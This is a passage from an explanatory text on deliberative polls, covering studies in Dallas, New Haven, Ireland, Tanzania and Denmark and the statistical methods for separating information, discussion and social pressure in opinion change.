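America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, with a control group of 844. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the 26 proposals that divided Republicans from Democrats most sharply. On each, at least 15 percent of Republicans started at one end of a scale from 0 to 10 and at least 15 percent of Democrats started at the other.

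The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The averages for four of them show how differently this can happen.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
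| Pass a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

In the first three rows, the gap narrowed because both parties moved in the same direction and one moved further. Democrats became much less enthusiastic about the savings bond, which a Democratic presidential candidate was promoting. In the last row, support fell in both parties and the gap grew. Reporting only the gap would hide these shifts, so each party's average should appear alongside it.

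On all 26 proposals, the people who had started at 0 and those who had started at 10 moved towards each other. Regression to the mean would produce some of this convergence, but it should have affected the control group too, and Fishkin and colleagues found that the participants' extremes converged significantly more than the control group's on every proposal. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less at the start.

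Sanders suspected that the organisers' outlook explained results in Europe, but a generally liberal atmosphere cannot fully explain the results here, because participants moved to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy. Fishkin and colleagues' explanation is that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify their views, and that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments. This is plausible, but party averages alone cannot show that arguments persuaded any of the participants.

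### A year later

Ten months after the event, most of the shift in opinion had disappeared. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. On immigration, participants' score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34 over the same periods. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy opinions appears to have vanished.

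This fading does not show whether participants had been persuaded by evidence or had only been going along with the group. Opinions adopted under social pressure might well fade once the group disperses, but so might opinions based on evidence, once people forget the details and go back to their usual news sources in the middle of an election campaign.

A difference in voting intention did last. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Part of this difference may have existed from the beginning, because the control group started out slightly more conservative and more Republican. To adjust for this, the researchers used the control group to model how people's initial characteristics, including their opinions of both candidates, predicted their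 vote. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but those with moderately liberal scores favoured Biden more than predicted, so some effect of the event seems to remain.

The researchers attribute it to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, had more confidence in their own opinions and learned more about politics. Right after the event, participants were no better at saying which party controlled the House and the Senate, but they were better ten months later. So this knowledge cannot explain why their opinions moved over the weekend in Dallas, and it looks more like a result of their new interest in politics.

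### How much of the change knowledge explains

If an event changes opinions by teaching people facts, knowledge is a mediator, a step in the chain from the event to the opinion. The usual way to estimate its contribution is to multiply two numbers:

effect through knowledge = (effect of the event on knowledge) × (effect of knowledge on opinion)

In the 2009 poll, participants gained about 0.96 of a correct answer relative to the control group. Sanders estimated that each extra correct answer was associated with a change of −0.07 in support for immigration and +0.03 in support for climate action, neither distinguishable from zero. By this measure, knowledge explains almost none of the opinion change, since the effect through knowledge is about −0.07 points for immigration and 0.03 for climate action, compared with total effects of 0.38 and 0.37.

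Estimates of how much learning contributed to the opinion shift in Manchester differ widely depending on how we interpret the quiz score. On punishment, the regression predicts that a participant with no correct answers would have moved 0.013 towards leniency, while one with the average final score would have moved 0.059. If the final score reflects what people learned at the event, learning accounts for nearly four fifths of the shift. But the average score rose by only 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying that rise by the estimated effect of knowledge, 0.075, gives 0.007, or about an eighth of the shift.

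Luskin and colleagues defend using the final score by arguing that measured gains are misleading. Someone who answers every question correctly before the event cannot improve their score, yet people who already know a lot usually learn the most from new material. The argument is reasonable, but they also report that initial quiz scores predict opinion change essentially as well as final scores do. The regression therefore cannot distinguish people who learned a lot in Manchester from people who arrived well informed.

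The estimated effect of knowledge was larger for opinions on policing, which none of the quiz questions covered, than for opinions on punishment, to which two questions were directly relevant. This is another sign that the score reflects more than knowledge of the facts on the quiz. High scorers may have paid closer attention to everything, including arguments the quiz didn't cover.

Even a strong link between learning and opinion change does not show that learning caused the change. Suppose Dev scores well on the heating quiz and also changes his mind. He may be more curious or less stubborn than his neighbours, and either trait could help him learn and make him easier to persuade. Or he may have changed his mind first, to please Ana, and then remembered the facts that supported his new position. Randomly choosing who attends an event lets researchers estimate the event's effect on knowledge,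 but it does not rule out these explanations, because it does not randomize who learns. To rule them out, researchers have to vary the information itself, for example with an information-only arm, which gets the briefing materials but no discussion.

### Making the quiz more reliable

Short quizzes also make real effects hard to find. If the answers to any two questions have a correlation of *r*, a quiz with *k* questions has a reliability of

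*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the average correlation between questions (*r*) is 0.2, six questions give a reliability of 0.6.

Gains are much less reliable than scores, because they contain the noise from both quizzes. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of *c*, the reliability of the gain is

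(reliability of the quiz − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.4, the reliability of the gain is one third, so two thirds of the variation in people's apparent learning is noise. A true correlation of 0.3 between learning and opinion change would show up as about 0.17, and a study with a few hundred people could easily miss a somewhat weaker correlation. With 24 questions of the same quality, that reliability would double to two thirds. A null result from a six-question quiz, like those in the 2009 poll, is therefore weak evidence that learning had no effect.

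The choice of facts in a quiz matters as much as their number. The two facts that Manchester participants learned best, the size of the prison population and the number of life sentences, both suggest that Britain was already locking up a lot of people, so it is unsurprising that those who learned them became more lenient. If the quiz had covered the harm done by repeat offenders, learning might have been associated with a shift towards harsher views, or with no shift. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking advocates on each side to nominate facts they consider important, having the other side check them for accuracy, and reporting separately how well people learned each side's facts.

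### Changed opinions and better ones

A large shift in opinion does not prove that people deliberated well, since advertising changes opinions too. Luskin and colleagues want most deliberative polls to produce some net change, because otherwise policymakers would learn nothing from them that they could not learn from an ordinary poll. The prospect of change is a reason to hold deliberative polls, but the amount of change is a poor test of any particular one. An organiser judged by how far opinions move has an incentive to choose obscure topics and persuasive speakers.

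A change is an improvement only if it brings a person closer to their full-consideration attitude, so someone who already holds that attitude should not change it. Luskin and colleagues likewise explain that few people can be expected to switch sides completely, because many started on the side they would have chosen if fully informed.

If Edith rates heat pumps at 2 before and after the meeting, she may have ignored the discussion, or she may have listened carefully and found her objections confirmed. For signs of which happened, the organiser can check whether her quiz score improved, whether she can state the best argument for heat pumps in a way that Ana would accept, and whether her reasons have changed, for example from a vague dislike of new technology to a specific worry about the cost of rewiring. The same questions are worth asking about Dev, even though he changed his mind.

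## Using control groups to separate information from discussion

A deliberative poll gives people a briefing, hours of discussion, a chance to question experts and a reason to pay attention. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home can show that the poll as a whole changed participants' opinions, but not which part did. To find that out, researchers have to give different parts to different people, ideally at random.

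### Four arms and what they show

Suppose a housing association randomly assigns 800 tenants to four groups, or arms, of 200. Each tenant rates heat pumps from 0 to 10 in March and again in May.

| Arm | What tenants get | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-contact control | Two surveys and nothing else | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| Information-only | The briefing | 5.0 | 5.7 | +0.7 |
| Guided individual reflection | The briefing, with questions to work through alone | 5.0 | 6.1 | +1.1 |
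| Information plus discussion | The briefing and a day of small-group discussion | 5.0 | 6.9 | +1.9 |

The control group shifted by 0.3 for reasons unrelated to the briefing, perhaps news about gas prices or panel conditioning, which would have affected the other arms too. Subtracting that shift gives an effect of 1.6 for the whole event and 0.4 for the briefing alone. Getting people to work through the briefing added another 0.4 (1.1 − 0.7), and talking to other tenants added 0.8 (1.9 − 1.1). Without the reflection arm, the association would have attributed a shift of 1.2 to discussion, although people could have made a third of that shift by working through the briefing alone.

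Another group that answers only the May survey would separate the effect of the news from that of panel conditioning. If its average were 5.2, the news would account for 0.2 of the control group's shift and taking the earlier survey for 0.1.

None of these comparisons shows what discussion does without a briefing. Tenants may get more out of discussion when they have read something first, in which case part of the 0.8 comes from the combination of reading and discussion. Testing that would require another arm in which people discuss heat pumps without a briefing, which few organisers would want to run.

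### New Haven: two issues in a different order

Farrar and colleagues built a comparison group into the 2002 New Haven poll without denying anyone the chance to deliberate. The organisers had interviewed 1,032 people, and 133 came for the weekend to discuss two local issues, the future of the regional airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers randomly divided them into 16 small groups. On Saturday morning, eight discussed the airport and eight discussed tax sharing. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again, and in the afternoon the groups swapped issues.

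On a scale from −1 to 1, participants who had just discussed tax sharing had moved 0.313 away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Those who had discussed the airport instead had moved 0.012 the other way. After they discussed tax sharing in the afternoon, they moved 0.318 towards sharing. By the midpoint, the proportion of correct answers to two questions about tax sharing had risen by 40 percentage points in the half that had discussed it and by 6 points in the other half.

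The people discussing the airport had received the same briefing on tax sharing, were paid the same $200 to attend the same event, and knew they would soon discuss tax sharing themselves. Their opinions on it still did not change, so neither the briefing nor the prospect of a discussion seems to have been enough. However, each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two.

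On the airport, by contrast, support for expanding passenger service over ending it fell by 0.168 in the half that had discussed the airport and by 0.085 in the half that had not, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Neither half moved noticeably after that. Most of the change had probably happened before anyone arrived, and Farrar and colleagues attribute it to the briefing materials and conversations at home. They also note that the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and only seven that mentioned tax sharing, so participants had probably thought about the airport more. But a split-half design has no comparison group that stayed away from the event, so change that both halves share could equally come from the news or from panel conditioning.

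### Ireland: volunteers who could not attend

In 2011, an Irish project called We the Citizens held a pilot citizens' assembly with an additional information-only group. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) describes the results. Interviewers phoned 1,200 people, and about 360 were interested in a weekend of deliberation. The organisers invited 160 of them, and 100 came. Another 250 people who were interested but could not attend for practical reasons agreed to receive the briefing on one of the topics, how to close the government's budget deficit. Interviewers later reached 101 of them again. A further 400 people answered both surveys but neither deliberated nor received the briefing.

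Attendance was not randomly assigned, so this was a quasi-experiment. The deliberators were more interested in politics from the start, averaging 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.65 in the information-only group and 4.2 in the control group.

Opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 percent among deliberators and did not change significantly in the other groups. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49 to 91 percent among deliberators. It fell from 53 to 49 percent in the information-only group and from 50 to 46 percent in the control group, so the difference between deliberators and the other two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

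Another result shows why researchers have to subtract the change in the other groups. Deliberators' support for cutting public spending rose from 66 to 74 percent, which is statistically significant on its own. But support also rose by 5 points in each of the other groups, so only 3 points of the increase could be due to the event. With about 100 deliberators, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 10 points. A significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another do not show that the two changes differ significantly.

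Because the briefing might have moved people in opposite directions, O'Malley and colleagues also compared gross change on the eight questions it covered. Gross change was larger among deliberators on seven of them, but significantly larger on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of university fees. On both, the two advocates who spoke to the assembly agreed with each other. Participants may have found the shared case convincing, or they may have deferred to the experts because the experts agreed. The information-only group read the same experts' arguments on paper, without seeing other people accept them.

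### Tanzania: a video or two days of deliberation

The largest of these experiments took place after Tanzania discovered natural gas worth roughly 15 times its annual GDP. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods about what the country should do with the gas. In 100 of these places, chosen at random, survey teams showed 702 people a balanced half-hour video. They then invited 401 of the viewers, also chosen at random, to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 went. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned the whole original sample and reached 93 percent.

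The table gives each arm's effect in standard deviations, relative to people in places where nobody saw the video. An effect of −0.29 would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 39th percentile. The deliberation column covers everyone the organisers invited, including the 31 who did not go.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | 0.27 |
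| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying it out as cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The video alone had no significant effect on any of the five opinions. Deliberation clearly affected three of them, and the effect on transparency was borderline. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how important it was to give money directly to households with children or elderly members. Deliberators' average fell from 7.4 to 6.1, while the control group's fell from 7.4 to 7.0 and the video group's rose from 6.9 to 7.1.

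Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, rather than the information, changed opinions. They base this partly on the claim that the two arms' gains in knowledge were statistically indistinguishable, but their estimates do not support that claim. The gains were 0.33 and 0.13, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06, so the gap between them is at least two and a half times its standard error. Deliberators seem to have learned considerably more, which is unsurprising after two days of questioning experts.

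That weakens the conclusion. If opinions move in proportion to what people learn, the video should have lowered support for cash payments by about 0.11, because it produced a gain in knowledge about 39 percent as large as the deliberators'. The estimate was −0.01, but its margin of error extends to about −0.12, so the data cannot quite rule out an effect of information alone on this question. The same is true for the question about exporting the gas. Discussion probably did add something, since it would be a coincidence for both estimates to be so close to zero if the video had an effect.

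The quiz also shows why a no-contact control group is useful. *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, breaks the results down by question. Among deliberators, the share who knew where the gas was rose from 54 to 85 percent. But it also rose from 48 to 67 percent in the control group, so well over half of the deliberators' gain might have happened without the video or the event.

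### Did peers or facilitators lead the Tanzanian groups?

Participants met in 25 randomly assigned groups of about 15, which the organisers reshuffled halfway through. By chance, some people joined groups whose other members started out more favourable to a policy. If participants conform to those around them, they should end up more favourable too. Sandefur and colleagues tested this with the equation

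final opinion = constant + *a* × own first opinion + *b* × average first opinion of the others in the group

where *b* measures the pull of the group. On the four topics the groups discussed, *b* was −0.10, −0.19, 0.14 and −0.02, and none of these differed significantly from zero. Repeating the test with only the male, richer or more educated members' opinions in the average also gave no significant results.

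This is weaker evidence against conformity than it looks. The standard errors are about 0.2, so a pull as strong as 0.5 remains possible on cash payments. The first survey is also a problem, because in the full sample people whose first answers were a standard deviation higher gave later answers at most 0.19 higher, and on two of the topics there was almost no relationship. If first answers predict people's own opinions a few weeks later so poorly, they are also a poor guide to what groupmates said in the room. This noise pushes *b* towards zero even if people were conforming.

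The facilitator test is more precise. Earlier research on deliberations over oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe had found that the leaders largely drove the results, so the Tanzanian organisers trained facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves and assigned them to groups at random. When a facilitator's view was one unit higher, participants' final opinions were only 0.02 higher, with a standard error of 0.03. Sandefur and colleagues also compared facilitators' views with how facilitators and note-takers described each discussion. The only significant relationship was negative, so those descriptions leaned away from the facilitator's view.

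Both tests compare groups with each other, so they cannot settle the worry Sanders raised about organisers influencing every group alike. (The next section covers tests for social pressure within groups, including homogenization.)

### Talking compared with thinking alone

The philosopher Robert Goodin argues that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads, and that talking mainly serves to prompt it. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) tested whether talking adds anything. With the cooperation of two US senators, they recruited 402 of the senators' constituents to consider immigration reform and randomly assigned them to three groups.

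In the public arm, 198 people joined moderated text chats of 45 minutes to an hour, in groups of two to nine. In the individual arm, 102 people worked through a questionnaire that imitated the chat platform. They watched the same videos, answered questions about the same trade-offs, and could not rush through the screens. In the information-only arm, the remaining 102 people had access to all the same material but could skip it.

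Afterwards everyone answered 41 questions in nine categories, including satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and trust in government. Averaged across all the questions, people in the public deliberation group scored 5.8 percentage points higher than those who received only information, and people in the individual deliberation group scored 3.3 points higher. The 2.5-point difference between the two deliberation groups is statistically significant. People who deliberated alone therefore got more than half the benefit of the online discussion.

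The average hides a lot of variation. Some of the larger gaps concerned how participants felt about the session:

| Category | Public | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | 10 | 4 |
| Belief that they had learned or changed their minds | 9 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers on a quiz | 4 | 7 |

People who had talked were more likely to say they had learned something, but people who had worked alone did better on the quiz. The experiment offers no evidence that talking improves learning. It also doesn't show that talking impairs learning, because the quiz gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.4) and six questions of varied difficulty make a very noisy test.

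The 5.8 points come from a survey given only after the session, which asked people whether they thought their views had changed. The survey does not show how far their positions on immigration actually moved, or in which direction. The experiment also lacked a no-contact control group, so it cannot isolate the effect of the information.

### Change before the discussion begins

Two other studies suggest that discussion matters less than preparation. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied the 12-person Australian jury on the Bloomfield Track. The jurors answered questions at the start, after hearing the evidence and again after the formal discussion. Their attitudes changed more while they took in information than while they discussed it.

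The second study, Andersen and Hansen's *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen* (2002), covers a deliberative poll in which 364 Danes considered whether their country should adopt the euro. Andersen and Hansen surveyed the participants on recruitment, on arrival, at the end of the weekend and three months later. The table shows how many people changed their answer to two central questions in each period, and how far the average moved on a 0–100 scale.

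| Would the euro... | Measure | Before the weekend | During it | In the three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help Danish business? | Changed their answer | 52% | 42% | 50% |
| | Shift in average | −3 | +5 | −5 |
| harm the welfare state? | Changed their answer | 58% | 53% | 58% |
| | Shift in average | +10 | −2 | −4 |

More people changed their answers before the weekend than during it. But almost as many changed them in the three months afterwards, when there was no event, which suggests that much of this change is the ordinary instability of survey answers. Neither period consistently produced larger shifts in the averages. The average moved more during the weekend on business, but more beforehand on welfare.

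The surveys themselves may have caused some of the change. O'Malley and colleagues note that participants did not answer every survey in the same way. On the business question, 5 percent chose the middle option on recruitment, 14 percent on arrival, 17 percent at the end of the weekend and 2 percent three months later. Perhaps participants became less certain and then made up their minds, but a change in the form of the questionnaire could produce the same pattern. A repeatedly surveyed control group would have helped settle this. The Danish organisers had only one survey of about 1,000 other people, which allows a comparison of averages but not of individual changes.

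In the Danish data, learning was split more evenly between the period before the event and the event itself. *Knowledge Gain and Attitude Change During a Deliberative Poll* (2022) quotes Hansen's finding that about a third of participants learned both before and during the event, slightly under a third learned only before it, and slightly under a third learned only during it.

These results conflict less with those from Ireland and Tanzania than they first appear to. The jurors and the Danes knew they would have to discuss the subject with strangers, which gave them a reason to study it that an Irish volunteer who received a briefing at home did not have. Expecting a discussion can therefore change people's views before it begins, and that change is still an effect of the discussion. The New Haven results are a reason not to rely too much on this explanation, because participants there who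 expected to discuss tax sharing that afternoon had not changed their views at all.

The order of the stages also affects the result. If the most persuasive fact about heat pumps is that the old flue is unsafe, the stage where it first comes up will produce most of the change. Goodin and Niemeyer might have found the opposite if the discussion had come before the briefing.

### What else discussion adds

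Suppose a large experiment finds that the briefing alone changes nothing but the briefing plus discussion changes a lot. Something other than good arguments between participants may explain the result, because the discussion arm differs from the information-only arm in many other ways. Its members spend more time on the subject, and pay closer attention because they may have to defend what they say. They can question experts about anything they don't understand. They also learn what everyone else thinks, and some of them will want to be liked.

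Any of these could account for the whole difference. If Edith ignores the briefing at home but supports heat pumps after an afternoon with four enthusiastic neighbours, the experiment will show no effect of information and a large effect of discussion. The result will be the same if Ana answered her objections one by one. Worse, conformity produces exactly the result researchers hope to see, because people who read a briefing alone face no pressure from peers.

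Some evidence suggests that arguments change opinions. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom in every small group at a national deliberative event and rated how well people justified their claims. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted opinion change. This is much more direct evidence about the mechanism than a comparison of averages. But nobody assigned the arguments at random, and people may save their best ones for listeners who already seem open to them. Being addressed directly is also a social experience, which may itself influence opinions, whatever the quality of the argument.

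To go further, researchers can add arms that contain only some of the ingredients. The housing association could give one group of tenants the briefing, the reflection questions and a tally of how other tenants had voted, with no reasons. Another group could get the briefing, the questions and an anonymous transcript of the arguments, edited so that each side has equal space and nobody can count supporters. The reflection arm moved by 1.1. If the tally group moves by 1.7 and the transcript group by 1.2, then knowing what others think has more influence than knowing why. If the numbers are the other way round, arguments are doing more of the work. (Researchers testing an AI mediator have used an arm that shows participants other people's opinions, which a later section describes.)

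These additions may not sum to the 0.8 that live discussion added, because participants can't get replies from a transcript. A tally can also be evidence, as it was when the residents' independent votes bore on whether heat pumps were cheaper. The extra arms would separate the influence of reasons from that of the tally, but they wouldn't show whether the tally deserved any weight.

The association could add an even cheaper control group that only raises motivation. It would tell half of the information-only tenants that someone will phone next week and ask them to explain their view. If these tenants change their views as much as the tenants who met, the meeting itself may have been unnecessary.

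### Protecting the comparison

An information-only arm is only useful if people take in the information. O'Malley and colleagues could not confirm that the Irish volunteers had read their briefing, though they thought it likely. If a share *c* of an arm reads the briefing and it has no effect on anyone else, then

effect on readers = average effect on the arm / *c*

In the invented experiment, the briefing had an average effect of 0.4. If only half the tenants opened it, its effect on those who did was 0.8. Guided reflection also had a total effect of 0.8 relative to the control group (1.1 − 0.3), so the reflection questions may only have made sure that people read the briefing.

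The Tanzanian researchers avoided this problem by showing the video in person, and all 702 people they selected watched it. Minozzi and colleagues stopped people in their individual arm from skipping ahead. Organisers who have to send a document can check whether people read it by asking about a few facts that appear nowhere else. Simply dropping those who fail would bias the comparison, because the remaining readers would be keener than the people in the arm they are compared with.

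People also drop out, and not at random. Suppose 20 of the 200 tenants in the discussion arm leave and don't answer the May survey. The other 180 average 6.9. If the missing 20 would have averaged 2, the true average for the arm is 6.4, and its lead over the information-only arm is 0.7 instead of 1.2. About two fifths of the apparent effect came from losing opponents of heat pumps.

Minozzi and colleagues faced this risk because participants in the public arm had to turn up at a fixed time, while everyone else could take part at any time. Another 32 people joined a chat but never completed the survey. The researchers weighted the remaining participants so that the arms matched on age, education, party and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much the people who left had disliked the chat.

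Sandefur and colleagues used a method that assumes less. Interviewers had reached 3.4 percentage points more of the people invited to deliberate than of the control group, so the researchers calculated the effect under the most and least favourable assumptions about who the extra respondents were. The effect on support for cash payments stayed between −0.34 and −0.21, so missing people cannot explain it. Organisers can also prevent much of the problem by asking everyone to commit to the same session date and length, then assigning them to groups only once they arrive.

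Small samples are harder to fix. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two arms, researchers need about

16 / *d*²

people in each. A difference of 0.3 takes about 180 per arm, and a difference of 0.15 takes about 710. Discussion groups raise the requirement, because people who talk to each other are no longer independent. With groups of *m* people whose final answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For groups of eight and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.35, which turns 180 people into about 240. New Haven had 132 usable participants in total, so it could detect only large differences. An organiser who can afford 400 people will usually learn more from two well-chosen arms than from four small ones.

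Organisers should check self-reported change against recorded answers. Dev may sincerely say that the meeting changed his mind even though he gave the same answer in March and May, and Edith may have moved three points without noticing. Organisers should ask the same policy questions before and after the meeting, in confidence and in the same format, and measure satisfaction separately by asking how worthwhile the day felt.

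## Testing small groups for social pressure

An experiment can show that discussion changed people's opinions without showing whether they were responding to arguments or to social pressure. A deliberative poll provides another way to investigate, because it divides participants into a dozen or more small groups, and social pressure should produce a pattern across them. The Manchester researchers looked for this pattern in 20 groups and found little sign of it. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues developed the idea into a general test and applied it to 21 deliberative polls.

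### Three signs of pressure

People in a discussion tend to seek approval and avoid open disagreement, so Luskin and colleagues expect social pressure to have three effects. Opinions within a group should become more alike (homogenization). The group's average should move toward the end of the scale it started closer to (polarization, which here doesn't mean parties moving apart). The average should also move toward the initial views of the more advantaged members, who are often more assertive and listened to more (domination). The researchers count men and people with above-median education or income as advantaged.

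With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, the three measures are

*H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂

*P* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *e*

*D* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *a*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of opinions in the group and *m* is their average, before (1) and after (2) the discussion. The value of *e* is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. The value of *a* is 1 if the advantaged members' average started above the whole group's and −1 if it started below. Positive results mean homogenization, polarization and domination, and negative results mean their opposites.

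Suppose the five residents rate the heat pump plan like this, and Ana and Carla have the highest incomes.

| Resident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Carla | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Dev | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Edith | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The spread fell by 0.08, so *H* is 0.08. The average started above 0.5 and rose by 0.1, so *P* is 0.1. Ana and Carla, the richest members, started at 0.8 on average, above the group's 0.6, so *D* is also 0.1. If Dev and Edith were the richest instead, *D* would be −0.1, even though everyone's answers would be the same.

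The group shows all three signs of pressure, but the engineer's report on the unsafe flue could have produced the same numbers. The test therefore needs many groups discussing many subjects.

### What 21 polls found

Weighing the merits of a question should move people closer to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration. This could bring their opinions together or drive them apart, depending on what shaped those opinions beforehand. Like-minded neighbours, one-sided media and social inequality push opinions away from the middle, so deliberation should bring them back towards it. Inattention and ignorance keep opinions near the middle, so people who learn more should spread out. Luskin and colleagues see no reason to think either kind of force is much stronger. They therefore expect good deliberation to produce homogenization, polarization and domination each about half the time,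 and social pressure to produce all three far more often.

The data cover 5,736 people in 372 small groups, mostly in Britain and the United States. Counting each group once for every policy question it discussed gives 2,601 cases.

| Measure | Share of cases above zero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
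| Domination by the more educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by the better off | 48.5% | 0.000 |
| Domination by members with all three advantages | 46.6% | −0.015 |

Only homogenization happened in more than half of the cases. The excess over half is too large to be chance, since the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, but the effect is small. Luskin and colleagues illustrate this with a group of 20 whose opinions have a standard deviation of 0.245. If just two members each move 0.1 closer to the average, the standard deviation falls by 0.015, which is more than it fell on average in the polls.

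Participants did move from their first answers, even though the averages are small. Individual opinions shifted by 0.203 on average, and group averages by 0.092. Some of this is noise, especially in the individual figure, but 0.092 is a substantial shift for a whole group's average.

A single poll would usually miss an effect of this size. If only chance were at work, the members of each group would be as likely to move closer together in their views as further apart. With 15 groups discussing one question, members would have to move closer together in at least 12 of them before an organiser had good reason to suspect anything but chance. If the true rate is 59.5 percent, that will happen only about 8 percent of the time.

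### Where pressure could hide

The argument depends heavily on the prediction of an even split, which Luskin and colleagues describe as a guess. If participants' opinions had started out bunched near the middle because few had thought about the subject, good deliberation alone would have made most groups more varied. A rate of 59.5 percent would then suggest a good deal of pressure. If opinions had started out too far apart, the same rate might occur without any pressure.

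The researchers reply that all three results fit the idea that outside forces had pushed opinions too far outward and deliberation was correcting this. Opinions became slightly more alike and moved slightly away from the extremes and from the views of the advantaged, whereas social pressure should have made all three measures positive. They add that the differences are too small to take very seriously.

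However, conformity does not have to polarize a group. The students who yielded in the line experiment joined the majority without going beyond it. When people drift toward their group's average, the spread narrows but the average stays the same, so *H* will be positive and *P* and *D* will be near zero. The polls' results were close to this. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, the standard deviation falls by that fraction. A fall of 0.013 from a starting value of 0.245 then means that people moved about 5 percent of the way, which would be a minor flaw in a deliberation if conformity caused it.

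Conformity could be stronger than the net change indicates if something else widened the spread of opinion at the same time. Suppose learning raises a group's standard deviation by 0.03 and conformity lowers it by 0.043. The net fall is only 0.013, which hides most of the conformity. Luskin and colleagues found that the results for individual cases cluster tightly around zero, so it is unlikely that many groups conformed heavily while many others became more divided. But opposing effects within the same group would also leave results near zero.

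The domination measure hides movement in opposite directions. Less educated members moved 0.023 toward the initial average of the more educated, who moved 0.057 in the opposite direction. The same happened with gender and income. Luskin and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that what should matter in a democracy is where the whole group ends up. That is reasonable, but an organiser who wants to know who influenced whom should report the two movements separately. Even then, regression to the mean would bring the two sides closer, because part of the initial gap between a handful of men and a handful of women comes from noise in their answers.

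A bigger problem is that the analysis has no control group of people who answered the same surveys without deliberating. Second answers may simply be less noisy than first ones. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.245, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.15 to 0.13 would account for nearly all of the average homogenization. Control groups also converged in the forums run for the technology company Meta, which the next section describes. If the spread instead normally grows between surveys, a fall of 0.013 understates how much the discussions homogenized opinion. To correct for either error, an organiser should sort the control group's answers into imaginary small groups, calculate *H* for each, and subtract the average from that of the real groups.

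### Why other groups go to extremes

The results are surprising given older research on group discussion. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reviews experiments in which groups and their members moved further in the direction they already leaned.

The research began with J. A. F. Stoner, who gave management students 12 dilemmas about risk. In one, they had to state the lowest chance of success that would justify leaving a secure job to join a new company. The students answered alone, then had to reach unanimous decisions in groups. Twelve of the 13 groups took more risk than their members had favoured beforehand. Later researchers found dilemmas that made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on where the group started, and groups that started closer to an extreme shifted further.

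Something similar happens in political discussions. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, two cities in Colorado, and grouped them with others from their own city. After discussing global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more uniform, so the groups homogenized as well as polarized.

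*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries and found that juries awarded more money than their median member had favoured before deliberating. When jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

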